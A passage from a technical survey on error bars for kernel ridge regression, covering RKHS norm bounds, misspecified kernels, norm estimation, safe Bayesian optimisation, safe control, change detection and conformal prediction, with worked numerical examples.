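The function r is zero at every data point, so for every number c, f* and f* + cr agree there and produce the same outputs under the same noise. At x_0, r equals k(x_0, x_0) − k_t(x_0)ᵀK_t⁻¹k_t(x_0), which is positive if the kernel is strictly positive definite, meaning that K_t is invertible for any set of distinct inputs. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels have this property.

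In the two-point example, with inputs 0 and 1 and the kernel exp(−(x − x')²/2), take x_0 = 3. Then r(3) = 0.97, so adding cr to f* adds 0.97c to its value at x = 3. If f* = 0.9k(·, 1), then f* has norm 0.9 and f*(3) = 0.12, while f* + 10r has norm 9.9 and a value of about 9.9 at x = 3. The two functions are equal at both inputs, so no test on the two outputs can tell them apart.

Suppose a procedure computes an upper limit for the norm from outputs at these inputs, and for every f* in the RKHS, the limit is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The outputs are the same for every c, so the limit must exceed the norm of f* + cr with that probability, however large c is. It must therefore be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

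The function r is also the worst case for the error bound. With exact measurements, the function of smallest norm through the data misses f*(x_0) by at most ‖f*‖ times the square root of r(x_0). Gamboa and Roustant (2025) note in *Non-asymptotic confidence regions on RKHS. The Paley-Wiener and standard Sobolev space cases* that the error reaches this limit when f* is proportional to r. Such an f* is zero at every measured point, so only B limits its size.

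Data can still show that the norm bound B is too small, but no finite set of measurements can show that it is large enough. The function of smallest norm that fits exact measurements of f* never has a larger norm than f*, so finite data give an underestimate, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. For example, if k(x, x) = 1 and f* equals 1.2 somewhere, then its norm is at least 1.2 and B = 1 is too small.

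Measuring more densely does not solve the problem when there is noise. For the kernel above, the functions xⁿexp(−x²/2)/√n! with n = 0, 1, 2, … are orthonormal in the RKHS, which follows from the power series of exp(xx'). The one with n = 20, multiplied by a million, has norm one million but never exceeds 0.0004 between 0 and 1. With 1,000 readings in that interval and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, adding it to f* changes the probability of any event in the data by at most 5 percentage points. At x = 3 it changes f* by about 25,000.

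### Which functions a kernel admits

A function lies in the RKHS if its norm is finite. The Matérn norm, like the squared exponential norm, is a weighted sum over frequencies, but its weights grow like a power of the frequency instead of exponentially. *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* (Liu and Singh, 2023) identifies the Matérn RKHS with a Sobolev space, which requires the derivatives up to order ν + d/2 to have a finite average square.

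The table compares the weights in one dimension for two kernels with the same length scale (γ = 1 for the squared exponential kernel), relative to the weight at frequency zero:

| Frequency | Squared exponential | Matérn, ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 8,100 | 97 |
| 10 | 72 billion | 1,331 |

In one dimension, a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 admits functions with corners. With ν = 3/2, it excludes corners but allows sudden changes in curvature. The squared exponential kernel excludes both, and even the constant function 1. Expanding this constant in the functions xⁿexp(−x²/2)/√n! gives a squared norm of 1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …, which diverges.

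Being outside the RKHS can be harmless, though. Cutting that series off after four terms gives a function of norm 1.5 that stays within 0.002 of the constant on [−1, 1]. Allowing a norm of 1.7 reduces the error to about a millionth. The function |x| is much harder to approximate because it has a corner. A function of norm B under this kernel has a second derivative of at most √3·B, so it can stay within ε of |x| only if B is at least 0.14/ε. For ε = 0.002, B must be at least 72, and the norm required may be much larger.

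*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns that a wrong bandwidth can also put f* outside the space, even when the user has picked the right family of kernels. Suppose that f* is a single squared exponential bump in one dimension, which has norm 1 under its own kernel. If the user's bandwidth is 20% too large, the norm is 1.06. At 40% too large it is 1.9, and from about 42% on it is infinite. A bandwidth that is too small increases the norm less, to 1.23 at half the correct value.

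### Error bars for a function outside the space

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, weaken the assumption. They require only that some function f̃ of norm at most B stays within a known distance ε of f*. The outputs are then those of f̃ with an additional error of at most ε each. In the prediction at x, these additional errors add up to at most

εΣᵢ|hᵢ| ≤ ε√t‖h_t(x)‖ ≤ (ε√t/√λ)·s_t(x),

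where the last step uses λ‖h_t(x)‖² ≤ s_t(x)². Adding this term to Abbasi-Yadkori's error bar gives a valid bar for f̃, and a further ε covers the distance from f̃ to f*. In the two-point example with λ = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, the bar at x = 0.5 grows from ±0.64 to ±0.75.

At the measured inputs, this penalty is on average of order ε√γ_t, so it grows with the data, whereas noise averages out. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 in three dimensions, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies it by about 2.4, ignoring constants. The corresponding regret is of order εT√γ_T, and Bogunovic and Krause prove that regret of order εT is unavoidable.

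Much of the factor √γ_t comes from bounding Σᵢ|hᵢ| through the Euclidean norm of the weight vector. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, avoid this looseness for a large class of kernels. They use a Lebesgue constant, which measures how strongly an approximation method can amplify small errors. In the bandit setting, they also split the domain so that an error in one region does not spread to the others. The penalty factor then grows only logarithmically or polylogarithmically.

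If ε is unknown, a learner can still make good choices, but it no longer has valid error bars. Bogunovic and Krause use a batch method, like Li and Scarlett's, that drops inputs according to the ordinary error bars. Because these may be wrong, the method may drop the best input. They prove that an input nearly as good always survives, and that the regret has the same order as when ε is known.

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2021) instead use likelihood ratios, which compare how well competing functions predict the outputs. They treat the Gaussian process as a working model whose prior may be wrong. Liu and Singh note that Neiswanger and Ramdas tested the method in simulations but did not analyse its regret.

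Flynn and Reeb derive their limit R_t from such a ratio. Their proof uses only the noise condition, so the limit holds for any f* and any kernel, and does not require B. But it constrains f* only at the measured inputs, because a function outside the RKHS can take any value elsewhere.

### What happens when users guess

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measures the damage from a wrong B in experiments with the safe search algorithm SafeOpt. The researchers generated 100 functions of norm 10 from the squared exponential RKHS and ran each setting 10,000 times per function, with 20 measurements per run and δ = 0.01. They tested three values of B and the common practice of using twice the predictive width.

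| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the width | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

The 13.4% highlighted in the paper's text comes from the worst of the 100 functions. On average, the accident rate stayed below the permitted 1% even with a bound four times too small. But the theorem guarantees 99% safety for each individual function, and an engineer has only one, so the second-to-last column is the relevant test. The table also shows why users are tempted to guess B too low, since nearly a third of the runs never started even with the correct B, and two thirds never started when B was doubled.

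The same paper reports that a band of twice the width failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average, with large differences between functions. The setup was demanding because the inputs covered only the interval from 0 to 1, while the check ran from −2 to 2, so three quarters of the checked interval had no data.

The kernel matters too. The paper gives two figures for unsafe runs with a Matérn kernel whose length scale was four times too long: 12.57% over all functions and 943 out of 10,000 for the worst one. These contradict each other, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are around ten times the permitted rate. Stretching the length scale fourfold can multiply a function's norm by up to 8 if ν = 3/2, so a B that is correct for the original kernel may be far too small for the stretched one. Using the squared exponential kernel with the right length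 scale for functions from a Matérn space made essentially no difference.

Overestimating B can also increase the regret of bandit algorithms. When Flynn and Reeb gave their algorithms B = 20 although the true norm was 10, regret could grow considerably. Doubling σ had little effect, probably in part because they set λ in proportion to σ² for most of the algorithms. A larger σ then leaves the factor σ/√λ in the error bar unchanged, while nothing offsets a larger B.

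### Estimating the norm from data

No procedure can bound the norm for every function in the RKHS, so each method that estimates the norm needs an extra assumption that excludes some functions.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, choose the norm bound B by simulation. At every step they generate 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and whose remaining weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. Their settings allow them to discard roughly the 78 functions with the largest norms, and they set B to the largest norm that remains. A neural network supplies a separate estimate that can only raise B. With 99% confidence over the simulation, B is then large enough with probability at least 90%.

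The theorem assumes that the norm of f* and the norms of the simulated functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on f* and essentially makes the method Bayesian. In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the 10% allowance. The test was lenient, however, because the simulated functions started with larger norms than the test functions. With 500 random weights between −1 and 1, the simulated functions have an average squared norm of 500/3 before any data arrive, or a norm of about 13. The test functions had norms between 1 and 10, so the early estimates were probably too high by construction.

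The method also uses local norms, an idea from *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024). The norm of f* on a small region can be smaller than on the whole domain, which permits narrower error bars there. This helps with Matérn kernels, which Tokmak and colleagues mainly use, but not with the squared exponential kernel. For functions in that kernel's RKHS, the values on any small interval determine the whole function, so the local norm equals the global one.

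Wenzel and colleagues instead extrapolate the norm from exact measurements of f* on finer and finer grids. For each grid, they compute the squared norm of the smoothest function through the measured values. These squared norms rise towards that of f*. If f* is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires, the gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing, so fitting a curve gives the limit. For example, squared norms of 3, 3.5 and 3.75 at spacings of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 extrapolate to a limit of 4, and so a norm of 2. A second version adds up the changes from grid to grid and aims for an upper bound.

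This method requires noise-free measurements, as when f* is the output of a slow computer program that a fast approximation will replace. It works for Matérn-type kernels but not for the squared exponential, and the user need not know exactly how smooth f* is. But the theorem concerns the limit of ever finer grids, and the fit would miss a narrow bump between the points of the finest grid used. Wenzel and colleagues add that a function outside the RKHS can be detected because the norms grow without limit. However, any finite sequence of growing norms may still level off later.

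Some kernels have a norm that is an average over the domain, and random sampling can estimate averages. For band-limited functions, which contain no frequencies above a known limit, the squared norm is the integral of f². For functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with a first-order Sobolev norm, it is the integral of f² + f'². Gamboa and Roustant draw inputs independently and uniformly, measure f* and its slope exactly, and assume a known limit b on f² + f'². Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

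‖f*‖² ≤ (average of f² + f'² over the sample) + b√(ln(1/δ)/(2t)).

If neither the function nor its slope exceeds 1 in absolute value, then b = 2. With 100 measurements, a sample average of 1 and δ = 0.05, the norm is at most 1.12. The assumed limits alone imply a norm of at most 1.41, so the data tighten an existing bound. Gamboa and Roustant also treat the harder case without slope measurements. For band-limited functions, their published bound uses the limit on |f*| instead of its square, so it is too small when that limit is above 1.

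*Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions* (2025) allows noise. It first builds a confidence region for the true function values at some of the measured inputs, then finds the largest average squared value within that region.

| Method | Kernel | Exact values needed | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokmak and colleagues | Any | No | Norm of f* behaves like the simulated norms |
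| Wenzel and colleagues | Matérn type | Yes | Extra smoothness, visible on the available grids |
| Gamboa and Roustant | Band-limited or first-order Sobolev | Yes | Random inputs, known limits on f* (and its slope) |
| *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions* | Band-limited | No | Known frequency limit |

### Learning the smoothness

A classical statistical argument shows that a cautious user who chooses a rough kernel to cover all plausible functions can't rely on the error bar to narrow by itself if f* turns out to be smooth. Suppose that a 95% interval at x must be valid both for the function 0 and for a rough function with a narrow bump of height a at x, and that the data barely distinguish the two, so that the probability of any event differs by at most 4 percentage points between them. If f* = 0, which is perfectly smooth, the interval contains both 0 and a with probability at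 least 86%, so its width is usually at least a.

Low (1997) proved more generally that an interval valid over a class of rough functions cannot, on average, be much narrower at the smooth members of the class. In one dimension, the best possible width at a point is of order t^(−ν/(2ν+1)) for a Matérn kernel. With 10,000 measurements, ignoring constants, this is 0.10 for ν = 1/2 and 0.022 for ν = 5/2. Requiring validity for ν = 1/2 therefore makes the interval almost five times as wide, even if f* has the smoothness of ν = 5/2.

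Giné and Nickl (2010) showed that bands can adapt if f* looks about as rough at coarse scales as at fine ones. This condition excludes functions that are rough only at scales too fine for the data to resolve. Wenzel and colleagues' extrapolation relies on a similar regularity.

Liu and Singh prove a corresponding limit for bandits: no single algorithm achieves the best possible cumulative regret in two spaces of different smoothness. In one dimension, the best exponent of T, the number of rounds, is 0.75 for ν = 1/2 and 0.58 for ν = 5/2. An algorithm that reaches 0.58 on the smoother functions cannot do better than 0.81 on the rougher ones, which over a million rounds roughly doubles its regret there, ignoring constants. An existing method that switches between algorithms tuned to different smoothness levels attains this exponent up to logarithmic factors. To achieve low regret on smooth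 functions, an algorithm must stop sampling places that look unpromising, but a rough function can have its peak there. Adaptation is possible if only the quality of the final choice counts.

### Where domain knowledge can supply B

For some kernels, what engineers usually know about a system before measuring it is enough to set the norm bound B. With the linear kernel in one dimension, f*(x) = θx has norm |θ|, so the maximum stiffness on a spring's data sheet can serve as B. For the first-order Sobolev kernel, limits on the function and its slope also give a value for B, as the bound of 1.41 shows. However, this kernel admits rougher functions, and its error bars are wider. If the function is known exactly at 0 and 1, the error halfway between them is at most 0.48 per unit of norm, compared with 0.17 for the squared exponential kernel used above.

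For the squared exponential kernel, limits on values and slopes do not bound the norm. The function from the start of this section has norm one million, yet between 0 and 1 it stays below 0.0004, with a slope below 0.008. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known formulas for the RKHS norm and finds no practically relevant, non-trivial case in which anyone has turned realistic prior knowledge into a numerical B.

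Bogunovic and Krause assume only that the function is within ε of some function with norm at most B, which is easier to defend. Between 0 and 1, the function of norm one million is within 0.0004 of zero, so ε = 0.0004 covers it there with any B. They note that universal kernels, such as the squared exponential, can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy if B is large enough. The user must then justify both B and ε, and for functions with corners a small ε requires a large B. The assumption also holds only where the approximation is good, so it guarantees nothing at x = 3.

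*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes to base safety on a limit L on the slope and a limit on the noise, because practitioners can interpret both. The guarantee doesn't use a kernel, but the interval is wider. In the two-point example with L = 1, errors of at most 0.1 and |f*| ≤ 1, the interval for f*(0.5) runs from 0.2 to 1, compared with 0.48 to 0.90 for the exact bound with B = 1. The data cannot confirm L either, since a steep spike may sit between two measurements. Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope limit is also unknown in practice and about as hard to estimate as the norm.

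## Using the error bar to decide when a prediction can be trusted

Anyone with a valid error bar can follow a simple rule: act only if the worst value inside the bar is acceptable. If f*(x) must be at least some limit h, the rule permits the input x when

μ_t(x) − η_t(x) ≥ h.

Otherwise the user gathers more data or falls back on a familiar safe action.

In the two-point example with h = 0.1, the closed-form bar of Flynn and Reeb permits inputs from about 0.31 to 1.14. It excludes the input 0, where the measured output was 0.5, because the lower end of the bar there is −0.03. Abbasi-Yadkori's wider bar permits no inputs.

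### Why pointwise bars are not enough

The rule favours inputs where the prediction happens to be too high, as the engineer did by picking the best-looking of 100 settings. Suppose we apply it to 1,000 settings, 900 of which have true values just below the limit. If we use pointwise bars whose lower end is too high 2.5% of the time, about 22 of these 900 pass by mistake. If 50 of the 100 good settings also pass, nearly a third of the permitted settings are unacceptable. With a uniform bar, the probability that any unacceptable setting passes is at most δ.

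The engineer may also act the first time a setting passes, so the bar must hold at all sample sizes at once.

The rule allows measurements only where earlier results looked good, so the choice of inputs depends on those results. Error bars that assume fixed inputs, including those of Teutsch and colleagues, therefore do not apply. The error bars of Abbasi-Yadkori and of Flynn and Reeb remain valid, as do the worst-case bars for bounded errors.

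### Growing a safe set of inputs

SafeOpt applies the rule to optimisation problems in which every trial must be safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). The user supplies at least one safe starting input, the limit h, the norm bound B and a limit L on the slope of f*. Each round then has three steps:

1. Enlarge the safe set. If the lower end of the bar at a safe input is ℓ, every input within a distance of (ℓ − h)/L is safe too, because f* cannot fall faster than L.
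2. Find the safe inputs worth measuring. These are the inputs that could still be the best, and those where a high value would make new inputs safe.
3. Measure whichever of these inputs has the widest bar.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after finitely many rounds SafeOpt finds an input within ε of the best one it can reach from the starting set.

Later versions drop L and apply the rule directly to each input. How far the safe set can grow in one step then depends on B. Take h = 0 and the kernel exp(−(x − x')²/2), and suppose that one exact measurement gives f*(x_1) = v. Split f* into v·k(·, x_1) and a remainder perpendicular to k(·, x_1), whose norm is at most √(B² − v²). At distance d, where the kernel has the value q = exp(−d²/2), f* is therefore at least

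vq − √(B² − v²)·√(1 − q²).

This stays nonnegative up to the distance d = √(−ln(1 − v²/B²)). For v = 1, the safe set extends by 0.77 if B = 1.5, by 0.34 if B = 3 and by 0.10 if B = 10. For small v the step is about v/B, so the safe set grows more slowly as it approaches the limit.

These small steps help explain why nearly a third of the SafeOpt runs in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* never started, even with the correct B of 10. The original version of SafeOpt also cannot cross an unsafe gap on a continuous domain, because each step adds only a ball of safe inputs, so it never finds the best input if that input lies beyond the gap.

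Sui and colleagues' theorem uses the very large multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues. With error bars that wide, the safe set would hardly ever grow, which is why a constant multiplier is appealing.

### Safe control with three error bars

Teutsch and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated system with a single number x as its state. The next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + f*(x), where u is the control input and f*(x) = exp(−x²)·sin(10x) is the unknown part. The controller minimises the square of the next state plus u², with u between −2.05 and 2.05, and it must keep the next state at or above 0.05x. Since it does not know f*, it requires

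0.5x + u − 1 + μ_t(x) − η_t(x) ≥ 0.05x.

A wider bar forces a larger u and so a higher cost. If the necessary u exceeds 2.05, the rule permits no input. The table gives examples for the case where the prediction is exactly right:

| State x | Widest bar that still leaves a permitted input | Cost if f* is known | Cost with a bar of ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 3.26 |
| −0.16 | 0.004 | 4.19 | no permitted input |
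| 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 1.87 |

A controller given f* would find a permitted input at every state between −2 and 2. But near x = −0.16, the margin is so small that no realistic amount of noisy data would be enough to find one.

Teutsch and colleagues set B = 1 and δ = 0.001 and computed the share of 1,000 states between −2 and 2 that had a permitted input. Abbasi-Yadkori's error bar gave the smallest share. When data were scarce, the 2021 error bar of Fiedler and colleagues gave a larger share than the new one, by less than 1.1%, but its factor grows like √t and it soon fell behind. After 1,000 measurements, the new error bar gave the largest share and the lowest cost, which was close to the cost with f* known.

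The differences are large from the start because the bars have different widths far from the data. There the prediction is 0 and the new bar is about ±1, so a permitted input exists for x ≥ −0.11, or 53% of the states. If λ = σ², as in the other tests by Teutsch and colleagues, Abbasi-Yadkori's bar is about ±4.7 or more, and no state far from the data has a permitted input. Capping that bar with the known limit |f*| ≤ B would remove this disadvantage. The formula that Teutsch and colleagues print for Abbasi-Yadkori's bar also counts the log determinant twice. If their code does the same, the noise part of that bar is up to 1.41 times too wide.

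The norm bound B in this test is too small, so the theorem does not cover the test. The function f* equals 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157, and the kernel, whose bandwidth is 0.071, is practically zero for this pair of points. The norm of f* is therefore at least √(0.976² + 0.976²) = 1.38, and the frequency formula for the squared exponential kernel gives about 2.4. With B = 2.4, the new bar would permit no input far from the data either, so the reported shares are higher than a correct B would give. The score also counts only whether the rule permits an input, without checking that the system then meets the constraint.

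In a second test the errors were squares of Gaussian variables, shifted to mean zero. With the new bar for sub-exponential errors, 71.6% of the states had permitted inputs at the end. The bar that combines truncation with a grid permitted none after 50 measurements. Chowdhury and Gopalan's truncated bar and the bar based only on the standard deviation never permitted any. These three did worse than a controller that relied only on |f*| ≤ 1, which would have found a permitted input at 53% of the states.

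### Learning a noisy system without leaving the safe region

In both of these uses the unknown function appears directly in the constraint. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) applies the rule to probabilities. It considers systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind, where the same control leads to a different path each time. For a control with parameters θ, one unknown function gives the probability that the system is in the safe region at time τ, and another gives the probability that it is in a region from which the operator can reset it.

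The method runs each chosen control many times, estimates the safety and reset probabilities from the runs, and fits them with kernel ridge regression over θ and τ. It permits a control up to time T if the lower limit for the safety probability is at least 1 − ε at every time up to T and the lower limit for the reset probability is at least 1 − ξ at time T. The reset condition ensures that the next run can usually start. The method tries the permitted control with the largest predictive width and stops when all permitted controls have a width below a chosen level.

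The theorem's error bar covers worst-case errors, so the method can choose controls based on earlier results. If m is the largest error in any estimated probability and λ = 1, the bar is s_t(x)(B + m√t), where B bounds the norm of the probability function. The number of runs per control determines m. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ once there are enough runs, but the constant in that condition is unspecified.

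With these settings the safe set grows slowly. For example, suppose a control is always safe, the probability estimates are exact, k(x, x) = 1, and B = 1, the smallest value possible for a function that reaches 1. After n measurements at this control and time, the prediction is n/(n + 1) and the width is 1/√(n + 1). The lower limit reaches 0.9 only after about 120 measurements.

A more accurate model also takes many more runs. For sufficiently smooth systems, the method stops after N controls, where N is of order 1/w³ and w is the chosen width, and of order N³ runs per control are enough. Halving w can therefore take eight times as many controls and 512 times as many runs for each.

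Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a square area with random disturbances near one spot. They started from a single safe control and tried 1,000 controls in each test, which took about 32 minutes on an ordinary computer. They set the multiplier and the smoothness parameters heuristically, so the theorem does not cover these runs.

They then measured how well the fitted model predicted the safety probabilities of 1,000 controls:

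| Tolerated risk (ε = ξ) | Mean squared error of the safety prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

Far from the data, kernel ridge regression predicts a near-zero probability that a control is safe, so its squared error on a safe control is near 1. The large errors are therefore consistent with a model that has explored only a small part of the control space. Predicting zero in unexplored places is also cautious, because the rule then treats unfamiliar controls as unsafe.

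The safety condition requires safety with probability at least 1 − ε at each time separately, which is weaker than requiring it for the whole path. If a vehicle left the safe region briefly and independently with probability 10% in each of ten periods, it would satisfy the condition with ε = 0.1, yet 65% of its paths would be unsafe at some point. Pointwise and uniform error bars differ in the same way.

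### Detecting where two systems differ

Error bars can also show that something has changed. Massiani and colleagues compare two data sets, for example from a machine last year and the same machine today. They fit kernel ridge regression to each and report a difference at x if

|μ₁(x) − μ₂(x)| > η₁(x) + η₂(x),

that is, if the two intervals do not overlap.

Their theorem follows from the triangle inequality. If the two true functions agree at x and both bars are correct, each prediction is within its own bar of that shared value, so the predictions differ by at most η₁(x) + η₂(x). With uniform bars, the probability of a false alarm at one or more inputs is at most δ₁ + δ₂. For ordinary numerical outputs, the theorem uses Abbasi-Yadkori's bar, so it allows the inputs to depend on past results and covers all sample sizes at once.

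The theorem does not bound how often the test misses a difference. But if both error bars are correct and the true functions differ at x by more than 2(η₁(x) + η₂(x)), the same inequality implies that the predictions differ by more than η₁(x) + η₂(x), so the test reports the difference.

With few data, the test can miss even large differences. Suppose the first data set is the two-point example and the second has the same inputs with outputs −0.5 and −0.8. At x = 0.5 the predictions are 0.62 and −0.62, a difference of 1.24. Abbasi-Yadkori's two bars add up to 1.28, so the test detects no difference, even though the outputs have opposite signs. The closed-form bars of Flynn and Reeb add up to 0.93, so with them the test detects the difference. Each bar fails with probability at most 5%, so the false alarm probability is at most 10%.

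The test can also compare variances if each output z is replaced by the pair (z, z²), because it then compares both the mean and the mean square. With a suitable kernel on the outputs, it compares entire distributions. For this purpose, Massiani and colleagues extend Abbasi-Yadkori's bar to outputs in infinite-dimensional spaces. In one simulation, two processes had the same mean but different noise. The test detected the difference with a Gaussian kernel on the outputs, but the version that compares only means raised alarms no more often than chance. When only the means differed, the Gaussian kernel was less sensitive than the means-only version.

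#### The bootstrap threshold

In their experiments, Massiani and colleagues replace the theorem's multiplier with one from a bootstrap, so the user does not have to supply B or σ. They draw two resamples of a data set with replacement, fit a model to each, and record the smallest multiplier at which the test would find no difference between the two fits. They repeat this many times and use a high quantile of the results. This gives much narrower error bars, but they call the procedure heuristic and do not prove a guarantee for it.

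In simulations with 100 points per data set, the false alarm rate with this threshold stayed at or below the chosen level. The test also did better than an earlier method by Hu and Lei when the functions differed only in a region with few measurements, because their method computes a single number for the whole data set.

The false alarm simulations used two data sets with inputs from the same distribution, which is a favourable case. Suppose both systems follow the same f*, a bump of height 3, but only the second data set has measurements near the bump. At the bump, the first prediction is about 0 with width 1, and the second is about 3 with width close to 0. The theorem's test raises no alarm because the first bar is at least B ≥ 3. But resamples of the first data set differ only through noise, so the bootstrap multiplier can be far below 3, and the bootstrap test then raises a false alarm.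 Resampling also scrambles the time order, so it can understate the noise when successive errors depend on each other.

#### Monitoring a system over time

To monitor a system, Massiani and colleagues use a test that compares a fixed reference data set with a sliding window of recent data. In their example, the state is a vector, and each next state is a fixed rotation of the current one plus small noise. The reference set has 2,000 points from five runs, and the window holds the latest 50. They changed the rotation after 200 steps, and the test detected the change before new data had filled the window. In higher dimensions, the test could detect only larger changes with the same amount of data. One likely reason is that the new rotation drove the system into regions that the reference data did not cover, where the error bars are wide.

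The theorem covers data sets that grow, but a sliding window also drops old points. A user can still apply the theorem by treating each starting time of the window as the start of a separate data set and dividing δ among these data sets. With 400 starting times and δ = 0.05, the term 2 ln(1/δ) in the error bar rises from 6 to 18, which widens the error bar only modestly because the term is under a square root.

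### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives intervals without requiring a norm bound or a noise level. Burnaev and Nazarov (2016) apply it to kernel ridge regression in *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression*. To test whether a value y belongs in the interval for the next output at x, they add (x, y) to the data, refit and compute all the residuals. They include y if at least a fraction α of the points, counting the new one, have residuals at least as large as the new point's.

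If all the points, including the next one, are i.i.d., the next point's residual is equally likely to have any rank. The interval therefore misses the next output with probability at most α, whatever the kernel, λ or f*. The same holds if the points are only exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

Because each residual is a linear function of y, the values of y for which a given old residual is at least as large as the new one form an interval, a half-line or another simple set. Once the user has the matrix inverse from the regression, they can find the exact answer without trying every y by sorting the at most 2t endpoints of these sets, which takes about t ln t operations.

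Burnaev and Nazarov compared these conformal intervals with Gaussian process intervals in simulations. The two were similar when the Bayesian assumptions held. For functions that broke those assumptions, such as a step function, the Gaussian process intervals did not consistently reach the intended coverage, while the conformal intervals approached it.

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee. With 19 or fewer earlier measurements, a 95% conformal set is the whole real line, because the new point alone makes up at least 5% of the data. The norm-based bar for the two-point example is informative because B = 1 adds information that is not in the data.

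The conformal guarantee is also an average over inputs. Suppose 95% of inputs come from ordinary operation and 5% from rare conditions. An interval that is always right in ordinary operation and always wrong in rare conditions still has 95% coverage, but it fails whenever a controller picks an input from the rare conditions. The average also does not carry over to permitted actions, because the rule selects for intervals whose errors make an action look acceptable, as in the example with 1,000 settings.

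A conformal interval does not reflect how little is known far from the data. With a Gaussian kernel, Burnaev and Nazarov show that its size there approaches a constant that depends only on the training data. If k(x, x) = 1, its half-width is (1 + λ)/λ times a high quantile of the training residuals. For example, with λ = 1 and plenty of data that are flat apart from Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the 95% interval is about ±0.4. If the function had a bump of height 3 outside the measured region, this interval would miss it, but a norm-based bar with a correct B would contain it.

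When past results determine the inputs, the points are no longer exchangeable, and the basic guarantee disappears. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, handle changing data by adjusting the level after each outcome. Let a_t be the level in use at step t, and let e_t be 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. The next level is

a_{t+1} = a_t + c(α − e_t), with a fixed step c > 0.

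Each miss lowers the level, which widens the next interval. Adding up these steps over T rounds gives

(average of e_t) − α = (a_1 − a_{T+1})/(cT).

The level stays between −c and 1 + c, because at 0 or below the interval is the whole line and cannot miss, and at 1 or above it is empty and always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks like 1/T for any data. With α = a_1 = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the miss rate is within 9.6 percentage points of 5% after 1,000 rounds and within one point after 10,000.

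This result limits the long-run share of misses but does not protect any particular action, so the misses may come at the worst moments. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, give some data points, such as recent ones, more weight. They show that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of distances, one for each old point, between the distribution of the data and its distribution after that point is swapped with the new one. The user usually does not know these distances.

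Conformal intervals therefore suit a passive forecaster who wants to be right at a stated rate, and Burnaev and Nazarov propose them for detecting anomalies in equipment data. A controller that chooses its own input needs an error bar that holds at that input, so it needs B or a similar assumption. A conformal interval also covers the next output, including its noise, while the norm-based bar covers only f*(x) and must be widened to allow for noise if it is to cover the next output.

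### Mistakes that the bar does not reflect

A wrong B, σ or kernel can make the error bar too narrow. The narrow bar looks the same as a correct one, so the rule then permits unsafe actions without warning.

A change in the system can have the same effect, because the theorems assume a single fixed f*. Take the constant kernel with λ = B = 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose 100 readings all equal 1. The prediction with Flynn and Reeb's bar is 0.99 ± 0.105. If the true value then drops to 0 and the next ten readings equal 0, the prediction falls only to 0.90 and the bar narrows to ±0.100. The interval runs from 0.80 to 1.00, far above the true value.

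The comparison test of Massiani and colleagues would detect this change at the first new reading. That reading alone gives an interval of 0 ± 0.73, which does not overlap with 0.99 ± 0.105. A controller can run such a test alongside the rule and discard its old data after an alarm. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and the rule relies on the old data until the test detects them.

The inputs must also include the variables that affect the response. If a robot arm's response depends on its load but the data record only its position, the same x can lead to different responses. The effect of the load then appears as noise, which does not have mean zero given the past if the load stays the same for many steps. Data from an unloaded arm can produce a narrow error bar that is wrong once the arm picks something up.

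Errors in measuring x matter if they change between training and use. If a position sensor reads 0.1 too high during both, the regression learns f* in shifted coordinates and its predictions remain correct. If someone recalibrates the sensor after training, the old data refer to the wrong positions. For the kernel exp(−(x − x')²/2), f* can differ by at most 0.1B between two positions 0.1 apart, so a user who knows the shift is at most 0.1 can add 0.1B to the error bar.

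## Whether the guarantee carries over to neural networks

Image classifiers and language models are usually neural networks, not kernel ridge regressions. A neural network computes a prediction f(x; θ) from an input x and many adjustable weights θ, which training changes in small steps to reduce the error on the data. The error bars of kernel ridge regression don't apply to trained networks in general, but they do in the limit of an extremely wide network.

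### A very wide network as a kernel method

Near the starting weights θ_0, a small change in the weights changes the prediction almost linearly:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ⟨g(x), θ − θ_0⟩,

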